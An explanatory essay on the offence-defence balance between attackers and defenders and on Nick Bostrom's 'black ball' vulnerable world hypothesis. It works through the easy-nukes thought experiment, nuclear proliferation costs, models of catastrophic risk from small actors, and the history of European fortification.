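# The offence-defence balance in technology and Nick Bostrom's "black ball" hypothesis

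## The two ideas: a balance between attack and defence, and an urn of inventions

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of international security developed the concept to explain why some periods have more war than others, and they usually express it as a ratio of costs, based on how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. The newer "black ball" hypothesis comes from philosophy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks whether one of the balls still inside is black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

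The two ideas come from separate literatures and overlap only in part. A weapon that is very cheap to use and very expensive to stop could well be a black ball. But a black ball could also be a technology that ruins a civilisation through pollution or an accident, with no attacker whose costs could be compared with a defender's.

### The price of attack and the price of defence

The worry that some weapons favour aggressors is old. In 1932 the World Disarmament Conference tried and failed to limit or ban "offensive" weapons. The academic version dates from the late 1970s. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, traces much of the later debate to two political scientists: George Quester, who wrote *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977), and Robert Jervis, who published an article on the security dilemma in 1978. According to a review by the military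 historian Michael Howard, Quester examined the history of Western warfare to see whether some weapons systems are better for stability than others, and whether arms control could use the answer. In the security dilemma Jervis described, one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours feel less safe, and so they arm too. The dilemma gets worse the easier attack is relative to defence, because each state has more to fear from the others and more reason to strike first.

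To put a number on the balance, Sean Lynn-Jones gave a simple example in 1995, which Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote and then take apart. Suppose a state must spend $3 million on its forces to mount a successful offensive against a state that has spent $1 million on defence. The balance is then 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use nearly the same measure: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. On both definitions a high number is good news for the defender. (Garfinkel and Dafoe turn the fraction over, so that 3:1 becomes one third and a bigger number means an easier attack. Both conventions are in use, which is a nuisance.)

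The two definitions differ subtly. If the balance is fixed at 3:1, an attacker needs $6 million to beat a defender's $2 million, and three times the defender's spending at any other level. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what a particular defender has deployed, so it can change as the defender spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it often does. They base their own definition on a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments, so the balance can shift merely because both sides invest more.

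Garfinkel and Dafoe's second complaint is that success is all or nothing under both definitions, whereas a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure might partly succeed, or succeed one time in five. So they first fix a level of expected success and then ask how small a budget would let an attacker reach it. One can also assume equal budgets and ask how well the attacker should expect to do. Budgets can be measured in dollars, in armoured divisions, or in the welfare a state gives up by arming. Welfare is closer to what drives a state's decisions but much harder to measure.

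Lynn-Jones imagines measuring the balance with an experiment at the US Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander gets a fixed sum, buys any conventional weapons and troops at current prices, and holds a position. An attacking commander gets a sum that rises from one run to the next, until the attackers win with some agreed frequency, say 70 or 90 per cent of the time. That year's balance is the ratio of the attacker's final budget to the defender's. Lynn-Jones would also accept a computer simulation. He admits that the set-up is arbitrary, but so is the basket of goods in a consumer price index, and economists can still use the index to see which way prices are moving. In practice, analysts make cruder assessments, mostly by asking whether existing technology makes it relatively easy for one state to conquer another of about the same strength.

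### Whose attack, and on what?

Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance rather than "the" balance of an era, because the ratio is defined only for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

The actors matter because states differ in geography, skill and much else. Lynn-Jones notes that on Glaser and Kaufmann's approach even a single pair of states has two balances, one for each direction of attack. If only one of them has a fortified border, how hard it is to invade depends on which state is attacking. Some theorists prefer a single balance for the whole international system, arguing that military technology spreads quickly and is in principle available to everyone. A single balance describes broad historical trends tolerably well but is a poor guide to any particular war.

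The objective matters even more. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because they favour the defender when the attacker wants to conquer a country but the attacker when it wants to destroy a city. Most proponents of offence-defence theory, Lynn-Jones reports, think that nuclear weapons shifted the balance heavily towards defence, by which they mean defence against conquest. A state that tried to conquer a nuclear-armed rival would probably lose its own cities, so a weak state with a secure arsenal can hold off a much stronger one. An attacker that wants only to destroy a city needs just one warhead to get through, and Bostrom suspects that no technology may ever offer real protection.

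First-strike advantage, which is how much a side gains by moving first, is distinct from the offence-defence balance. Jervis originally included it in the balance, alongside how far money spent on attack goes against money spent on defence. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them.

Missiles show why the separation is sensible. If two rivals have equal nuclear arsenals and neither can shoot down an incoming missile, destroying a city is easy and protecting one is almost impossible, whoever fires first. But the gain from a surprise attack depends on where the victim keeps its missiles. If they are at known, exposed sites, the attacker might destroy them all and escape punishment. If they are on submarines that nobody can find, the victim can still retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability, and the attacker gains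 very little. The temptation to start a war therefore differs between the two situations, even though destroying a city is equally easy in both. According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s because both superpowers then had reasonably secure second-strike forces.

Scholars still disagree about whether the offence-defence balance helps explain war. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons, and concluded that leaders' perceptions of the technological balance have little effect on how likely war is. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite James Fearon's suggestion that easy attack could even deter cautious leaders, because it makes the outcome of a war more of a gamble. These are serious objections to the balance as a theory of what causes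 war. They are much weaker objections to using it to compare the costs of attack and defence, which is all that the question of black balls requires.

### The urn

Bostrom's urn holds every possible idea, discovery and invention. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial. Others are shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or both helpful and harmful. Nuclear weapons are a grey ball, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough to make a bomb, the ball might have been black.

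Nobody has yet drawn a black ball for humanity as a whole, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy. He mentions some partial precedents. The inventions that let Europeans project power across the oceans were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples had not drawn it themselves. A few local populations, perhaps including the Easter Islanders, may have contributed to their own collapse by cutting down their forests.

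Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." A government can ban a device, but the knowledge of how to build it remains, and if people forget it, others can rediscover it. Many researchers and firms draw from the urn at once, and each has something to gain from being first, so one inventor's restraint may make little difference. Bostrom also counts far more than machines as technology, so an ideology or a new way of organising people could in principle be a black ball too.

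The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise formulation is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

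1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or to protect global commons, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
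3. Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and there are a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Students of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers a lack of control within them. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, which societies can survive as long as one murderer can kill only a few people. Bostrom worries that states will remain unable to stop every murderer while the weapons available to individuals become more powerful.

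Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. With today's population the first figure is more than a billion people. As a share of humanity it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. For the second figure, the Great Depression is a useful comparison: world GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent and had mostly recovered within a few years. So the bar is high, but it is well short of extinction, and Bostrom chose it on purpose. He wanted a level of harm at which even someone who dislikes surveillance or world government might accept a good deal more of either to avoid it. (He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, for outcomes such as human extinction.)

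Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the VWH is true, adding only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is also rather hard to test. It has no date attached, so no run of harmless inventions could refute it. The word "sufficiently" makes it harder still to refute, because if civilisation drew something terrible and survived through slightly better policing, a defender could say that it had exited the default condition just far enough. The VWH still has content, but historical cases can show only how a black ball might arise, or how narrowly the world missed one, and not whether one is left in the urn.

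The hypothesis does not imply doom, either. Its prediction depends on technology advancing while the default condition stays in place, and people could in principle change that condition.

### Where the two ideas meet

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
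- Type-2a: powerful actors, usually states, are able to cause devastation and have incentives to do so, as they might if whoever launched nuclear missiles first could escape retaliation.
- Type-2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do some slightly damaging thing, and the damage adds up to devastation, as it would in a much worse version of global warming.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who sincerely expect it to do more good than harm cause devastation by accident.

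In terms of the offence-defence balance, a Type-1 black ball gives small actors an extreme and lasting offensive advantage. When theorists say that nuclear weapons favour defence, they mean that the weapons deter attacks, not that they block them. Bostrom points out that deterrence does not work on the apocalyptic residual, even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught, so the only defence that counts against such people is stopping the attack or limiting the damage. The same technology could therefore favour defence between two superpowers but overwhelmingly favour offence once private individuals could build it. A figure for the balance between states could not be used to predict this change.

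Type-2a fits the idea of a balance less well. The relative cost of attack and defence matters, but the main problem is usually first-strike advantage, which Glaser and Kaufmann treat separately. Bostrom also imagines a world in which conquest becomes very profitable again, perhaps because a new manufacturing technology has made raw materials more valuable. An attack could then become much more likely even if its cost had not changed.

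Types 2b and 0 involve no attacker. People who drive to work do not mean to harm the climate, and physicists who set off a runaway reaction by mistake would die with everybody else. The 3:1 ratio does not apply to these cases, because one side of it is an attacker's budget. One can still compare the cost of doing the damage with the cost of preventing it, which is often useful, but there is no attacker studying the defence and looking for a way round it. Bostrom suggests in a note that Type 0 could be seen as the limiting case of Type 1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people required falls to zero. At that limit, however, there is no longer a contest between attack and defence, so there is no balance to measure.

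### Opening and closing

In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers a dangerous capability. It closes if technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop that capability from causing unacceptable damage. It can also close if technology regresses so far that nobody can produce the capability any more, although weapons that have already been made may keep it open.

"Reasonably affordable" is a judgement about costs, so closing a Type-1 vulnerability means shifting the balance back towards defence. That shift may never come. If destruction still has the advantage at what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are near the feasible maximum, the world would be permanently vulnerable.

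A vulnerable world could still be safe if people stabilised it. Stabilisation means changing policing, governance or motives enough that an existing vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. The dangerous capability remains and attack is still easier than defence, but these changes prevent people from using it. This is why Bostrom discusses surveillance and global governance at such length, and why a reader can find the vulnerable world hypothesis plausible while disliking nearly everything that might follow from it.

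How long a vulnerability stays open can matter as much as how severe it is. Suppose an open vulnerability brings a 5 per cent chance of devastation each year. The chance of avoiding devastation for *n* years is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 90 per cent for two years, 77 per cent for five and 36 per cent for twenty. A protective invention therefore helps far more if it arrives in year two than in year twenty. Bostrom similarly argues that even a month's delay could be important if the dangerous technology imposes a significant risk every month until defences are ready.

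One therefore needs to know what shifted the balance, how long the other side took to respond and what the response required, as well as whether defence eventually caught up. Where things turned out well, it also matters how much the outcome depended on a convenient fact of nature, such as the difficulty of making fissile material.

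## Easy nukes: the thought experiment behind the hypothesis

Bostrom introduces the vulnerable world hypothesis with an alternative history in which fissile material is no obstacle to building a nuclear bomb. The story begins with a real event on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, an eminent nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend.

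In Bostrom's version, Szilard also realises that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He sees at once that he must keep this secret. Bostrom then considers what Szilard, and later the US government, could do about it.

### Secrecy, a ban and confiscation

Szilard first thinks of doing what the real Szilard did and asking the few physicists most likely to have the same idea to stop publishing. Most will ignore him unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the idea to more people. Physics also keeps advancing, and before long any inventive science student could work out the idea independently.

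Szilard then goes to Albert Einstein, and the two of them write to President Roosevelt, as they really did. Suppose they convince the government, and it bans nuclear physics everywhere except in a few secure laboratories. It cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities have to close their physics departments, which leaves many clever, resentful people with time to wonder what the secret is. Some of them guess it, some of those tell their colleagues to show that they know, and sooner or later somebody publishes it on principle. Bostrom gives a real precedent for publishing on principle. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because Howard Morland, who wrote the article, thought the secrecy itself was harmful.

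The number of people who know the secret matters more than how discreet each of them is. If 100 people know it and each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Bostrom calls one form of this problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-meaning people can each act alone, so the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everybody. Even if everyone in the United States kept the secret, a physicist in another country could make the same discovery.

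The remaining option is to confiscate the materials. Bostrom supposes that governments would find the political will to try this after nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities. They could not do without metal, but they could ban glass and seize batteries. Even then, broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and people would hide batteries. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who "want to 'see what would happen'" would destroy many more cities. The survivors would abandon the towns and live without electricity or glass. Governments would use paid informants and police raids to find prohibited materials, and would execute people on the spot for possessing them.

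Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The survivors would still remember how to build one, so if their descendants rebuilt civilisation, they would face the same problem as soon as they could make sheet glass and generators.

### What the real bomb required

Secrecy did not work very well for the real bomb either, and control over materials worked much better. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima with the help of spies, and Bostrom, following the historian David Holloway, thinks it would have needed only another year or two without them.

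Spending on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, shows why. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the costs by site to the end of 1945, which total about $1.9 billion, or $30 billion in 2012 prices. Some 80 per cent went on plants for producing fissile material, chiefly at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, took 4 per cent. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein makes the same point about Germany, whose physicists were not very far behind in their understanding but never came close to industrial production.

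Once a state has paid for the plants that make fissile material, it can make further bombs quite cheaply. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion, in 1996 dollars, for each of the first devices. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, cites another Brookings estimate of $4.9 million, also in 1996 dollars, for a much more powerful B83 thermonuclear bomb, including its research and testing. The comparison is rough, since the first figure spreads the cost of a whole new industry over a handful of bombs. But it suggests that the difficulty of making fissile material is far more effective at stopping small groups from building a bomb than at limiting the arsenals of states that already can.

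In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, began testing how far a country could get in designing a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates, later joined by a third, to design a "credible" weapon using only published literature. They finished in about three years. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, has released the surviving papers of this "Nth Country Experiment", including a notice in which the State Department described the result as a workable design.

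Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks people make too much of the experiment. Censors have removed the passages that would show whether the design was good. What remains of the laboratory's own critique suggests that the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. The best evidence that they succeeded is one physicist's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague had said the bomb would have gone off with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein guesses a few kilotons at most, "if anything", and adds that someone with a design would still be far from having a bomb.

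He is probably right that the experiment does not show nuclear weapons to be easy to design. James Frank, who edited the report, told audiences at the time that not just any three physicists could have done it; these ones ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and much weapons work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from documents. But the papers agree with the Manhattan Project's accounts about where the main difficulty lay. An appendix on costs identifies plutonium production as the major expense. It puts the plant at $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, so the three people who could produce a plausible design could not have run it.

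In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine, which SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons. Bostrom gives some of the credit to treaties and efforts against proliferation. Those efforts could focus on enrichment plants and reactors, which are large, expensive and few, but inspectors could not monitor every window pane if bombs could be made with ordinary glass, as in the thought experiment.

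Thieves could get around the barrier of producing fissile material by stealing it. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. One part in 100,000 of that total is about 18 kilograms. NTI's *Nuclear Security Index* counts 22 countries with weapons-usable material that thieves could get at. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed that somebody who already had the plutonium could make a crude bomb quite simply. The world's safety therefore depends partly on guarding existing material and keeping track of it. It also depends on production staying difficult, which is why Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make the plants smaller and cheaper.

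### Could anyone have known in 1933?

We now know that bombs made of glass and batteries are physically absurd, but Nielsen argues that nobody could have known this beforehand, so the thought experiment is still informative. One of his reasons concerns the price of energy. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs perhaps 5 cents wholesale, so the energy in a kiloton is worth about $50,000. Bombs are expensive because of the particular method physicists found for releasing the energy, and a physicist in 1933 had no way to rule out a cheaper one.

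Expertise was not much of a guide either. It was not obvious that bringing two inert lumps of metal together very fast could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to the US armed forces, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but he said that the atomic bomb would "never go off".

Another reply is that if some easy arrangement of matter could cause a catastrophe, it would already have arisen by chance in the last few billion years. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point. But there are so many possible arrangements that random processes have produced almost none of them. Nobody would expect those processes to assemble a reactor-grade fuel rod, for example, but a person who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous arrangements.

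None of this makes a real version of easy nukes likely, but people discovered that the bomb was hard to build only after they had started investigating it.

### How easy, and how destructive

Bostrom worries that in the easy-nukes world, hundreds of people would each destroy one city, without needing to know of each other or cooperate. A single person could not devastate civilisation even there, because building hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities without being caught would be a formidable job.

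If each bomb killed a million people, about 1,200 bombs would kill 15 per cent of a world population of 8 billion, which is the death toll in Bostrom's definition of devastation. The definition's economic threshold would probably be met sooner. If each attack killed a billion people, two attacks would be enough. A technology can therefore be a Type-1 vulnerability, in which small actors can do too much damage, either because moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or because extreme harm is moderately easy.

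Bostrom tests the idea with three variations on his story. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and this is plainly a black ball. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. Terrorist organisations would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so he thinks this might not quite count as a black ball. "Moderately easy bio-doom" also takes five semi-skilled people a year, but they make a biological agent, and releasing it once, in one place, is enough to kill billions.

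The work is no easier than before, but now a single success anywhere is enough. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them.

This also explains why nine nuclear states are not a Type-1 problem. If each government had only a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to destroy the world for its own sake, nobody would lose sleep over nine of them. The danger from states comes from ordinary motives, such as the fear that a rival might strike first. (Nine states do not mean nine people, though. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.)

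### One person in a million

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people who would carry out such an attack. One in a million is about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. He bases this on an argument rather than a survey. Human characters and circumstances are so varied, he argues, that for almost any terrible act, somebody would choose to commit it out of ideology, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He finds a partial parallel in malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, though he accepts that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

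Bostrom's "one in a million" is a share of the population, but calculating risk over time requires a rate, the chance that a capable person acts in any given year. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic looks the same. Suppose 10,000 people, picked at random, can use a weapon that needs to be used only once. If one person in a million is in the residual, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the group includes such a person. If it doesn't, nothing happens until somebody new joins or a member changes their mind. But if each of the 10,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of acting every year, the risk is about 1 per cent each year and about 63 per cent over a century.

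If each of *N* capable people independently has a probability *p* of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*Np*). Two papers on civilisation-ending plagues use this kind of model. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) multiplies a measure of how many people have the means by a measure of how likely each is to act, and concludes that a civilisation's expected lifetime is less than one divided by the product. It estimates the first measure from PubMed, the database of biomedical research, and gives humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries.

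*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes the one-in-a-million yearly rate and varies the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. If scientific knowledge is enough, and 180,000 people have it, the median wait for catastrophe is 3.8 years. If the project also costs $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median wait rises to 251 years. At $10 billion, the paper counts 228 people and families, and the same formula gives about 3,000 years.

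| People able to do it | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 228 | 0.02% | 0.2% | about 3,000 years |
| 2,755 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 251 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 69 years |
| 180,000 | 16% | 83% | 3.8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 8 months |

The table shows how much a barrier to entry can reduce the risk. People in the top row are no better intentioned than people in the bottom row, but there are far fewer of them. The need for fissile material has limited the number of people who can build a nuclear weapon in the same way. The figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the one-in-a-million rate, and the model assumes that every attempt succeeds and that nobody develops a defence over the years.

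### Why halving the residual helps so little

Better mental health care or less extremism might shrink an apocalyptic residual of a few thousand people, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He doesn't show the working, but one can reconstruct it.

Let *K* be the number of separate attacks needed to devastate civilisation with some new technology, and *N* the number of people in the residual who would each carry one out. If the technology is a Type-1 vulnerability, *N* is at least *K*. Halving *N* prevents the disaster only if *K* is between half of *N* and *N*. If *K* is 1 or 10, half the residual is still more than enough.

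Nobody knows *K* in advance, so Bostrom suggests a prior that is roughly uniform on a logarithmic scale. *K* is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. He suggests this because a technology that lets an average person kill a million people might about as easily let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On this scale a halving covers log₁₀ 2, or 0.30 of an order of magnitude. If *K* could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in the critical gap is 0.30 / 6, or 5 per cent. With three orders of magnitude, the chance is 0.30 / 3, or 10 per cent. If the residual is 8,000, *K* ranges from 1 to 8,000, or 3.9 orders of magnitude, and the chance is just under 8 per cent.

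The calculation is sound, but it leaves out time. It treats the residual as a fixed group who will all act once they can. Suppose instead that one use is enough to cause disaster, and that something halves each capable person's yearly chance of acting. With 10,000 capable people, the risk falls from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, and the median wait doubles from 69 years to 139. The extra time is valuable if somebody is working on a defence. With a million capable people, the yearly risk falls from 63 per cent to 39 per cent, but disaster within ten years is still over 99 per cent likely. Bostrom similarly thinks that when a dangerous technique is new and only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, screening them could make a real difference for a few years.

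### Is destruction getting cheaper?

The economist Robin Hanson is not persuaded that the world is moving towards easy nukes. In a 2018 post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in the technology world say it is becoming easier for small groups to do great damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers, but that he has not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Total lethality rose steeply until the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large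 support teams.

This is a good objection to anyone who says the danger is visibly rising. A reader of Hanson's post noted that the cost figures have a weakness, since thieves don't pay for development. A bigger problem is that a black ball need not come at the end of a trend. A chart of explosive power per dollar drawn in 1933 would have given no hint of fission, and if Szilard's walk had gone as it does in Bostrom's story, the line would have stayed flat until the day it jumped. The flat trend in the cost figures does weaken the case that a black ball is close, and anyone arguing that one is will have to point to a particular technology.

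Hanson also worries about how people might use the argument. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he fears that extreme, unlikely scenarios likewise make bad policy. One can invent a catastrophe that stronger government would cause as easily as one that only stronger government would prevent. He says Bostrom looked for overlooked benefits of governance and should have looked for overlooked harms too. That seems fair, and Bostrom admits he says almost nothing about the downsides, but the criticism applies only to the remedies and doesn't count against the hypothesis.

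### How many people want a catastrophe?

Other critics question the residual itself, arguing that very few people want mass killing for its own sake. Most terrorists have a political aim, which they could hardly achieve in a ruined world, and a government can sometimes bargain with them or deter them. The rest, such as members of doomsday cults, tend to be isolated and not very competent. On this view, motive and ability rarely coincide, so multiplying the number of capable people by an average rate of ill will greatly overstates the danger. The critics can also point out that although terrible attacks already look possible and some people would like to carry them out, the worst have not happened.

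If the risk of catastrophe had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years unharmed would still have been 45 per cent. If it had been 63 per cent a year, the chance of getting through even ten years would have been about one in 20,000. So history is good evidence that a million people cannot end civilisation today, though Bostrom never claimed they could, and weak evidence about much smaller risks.

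Suppose the critics are right about motive by a wide margin, and only one in 100 million capable people would make an attempt each year. With 10,000 capable people, the risk falls from 1 per cent a year to 0.01 per cent, which most people would live with. With a million, it is back to 1 per cent, because the hundredfold increase in access cancels the hundredfold drop in ill will. If anybody could do it, as in "very easy nukes", a population of 8 billion would be expected to produce 80 attempts a year.

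The point about competence also weakens as the technology gets easier. A project that takes five people a year requires recruitment, money, patience and the ability to keep a secret, which probably stops most would-be mass murderers. These requirements disappear if someone can make the weapon in an afternoon at the kitchen sink. The critics' argument is therefore strong for "moderately easy" technologies, perhaps including Bostrom's bio-doom, but weak for very easy ones.

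The argument for a Type-1 black ball therefore depends most on the premise that some technology will put enormous destruction within reach of a great many people before anyone has an affordable defence. Reasonable people might disagree about the size of the residual by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but the number of people able to act could be anything from a handful to 8 billion, a range of about nine orders of magnitude. Whether the argument holds depends on where in that range some future invention falls.

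The easy-nukes story offers no direct evidence for that premise, because it is about a bomb that does not work. It shows only that the premise is coherent and that people could not have dismissed it in 1933. Nielsen describes a rival view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as limited as they are now. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He also warns that the question is not about the laws of physics alone. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on what the immune systems of the people it infects can already recognise, which is an accident of history.

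## Land war: castles, cannon, trenches and tanks

Between the fifteenth century and the twentieth, the advantage in European land war passed between attackers and defenders several times. The side at a disadvantage usually found an answer eventually, and the record is long enough to show how. In the easy-nukes story, nobody finds a defence against the bomb. Scholars also developed the idea of the offence-defence balance with land war in mind, so land war provides the best evidence on whether easy attack leads to more war.

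### Siege cannon and the bastion

Medieval castles had high walls to stop people climbing them. The height was a weakness against artillery, because a tall, fairly thin wall is easy to hit and falls down when enough shot strikes its lower part. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) dates the change to the early fifteenth century, when siege cannon firing cast-iron balls made previously strong fortifications highly vulnerable.

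Italian architects, among them Francesco di Giorgio Martini and Antonio da Sangallo the Elder, developed a response in the middle and later decades of the same century. Their design, the *trace italienne*, had low, thick walls that could absorb shot. Bastions, angled platforms that jutted out from the corners, carried the defenders' guns. Gunners on one bastion could fire along the adjoining wall, so attackers had nowhere to shelter at its foot.

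Historians and political scientists disagree about how long the bastion took to restore the defence's advantage. Bressler and colleagues' dates put the design within several decades of the cannon. According to the military historian Michael Howard, defenders had a firm advantage by 1525, partly because of muskets. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) and *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) both give most weight to the seventeenth century, when the engineer Vauban was fortifying France for Louis XIV. Much of the disagreement probably comes from dating different things. A few architects could invent the bastion in a generation, but it protected a country only after the state had paid to rebuild its frontier towns, which took far longer.

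The new fortresses made conquest slow and expensive. An invading army that marched past one exposed its supply line, and if it left troops to watch the garrison, it had fewer for the campaign. Howard says most generals thought themselves lucky to manage one or two successful sieges a year. Frederick the Great complained that even a very successful prince could expect only a small frontier city, or some land that would never repay the cost of taking it.

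Cannon had a different result in Japan, where castles had helped to keep hundreds of warlords independent through more than a century of civil war. Firearms arrived in the mid-sixteenth century, and Toyotomi Hideyoshi used siege cannon and a large permanent army to take castle after castle, usually with few casualties. He had unified Japan by 1590, apparently before any of his rivals built a fortress that could stop him.

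European fortresses eventually lost much of their value because armies grew larger, rather than because guns improved. From the 1790s revolutionary France raised armies large enough to bypass border forts without leaving most of their men behind to besiege them. Commanders could also trust these soldiers to forage without deserting, so the armies needed fewer supply wagons. In 1806 Napoleon took Berlin 19 days after invading Prussia.

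### The cult of the offensive

By 1914 the defence had recovered again. Accurate, fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage wherever an attack came. Railways let them reinforce faster than the attacker could, because retreating troops destroyed the track behind them and many countries used different gauges.

Most European leaders wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) collects their statements. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, said that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". The Kaiser told departing troops in August 1914 that they would be home before the leaves fell. Some Belgian officers also wanted to attack, because they feared that people might otherwise ignore Belgium.

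Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, offered a mathematical proof that better firearms help the attacker. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and everyone fires one round a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten rounds a minute, the difference rises to 10,000.

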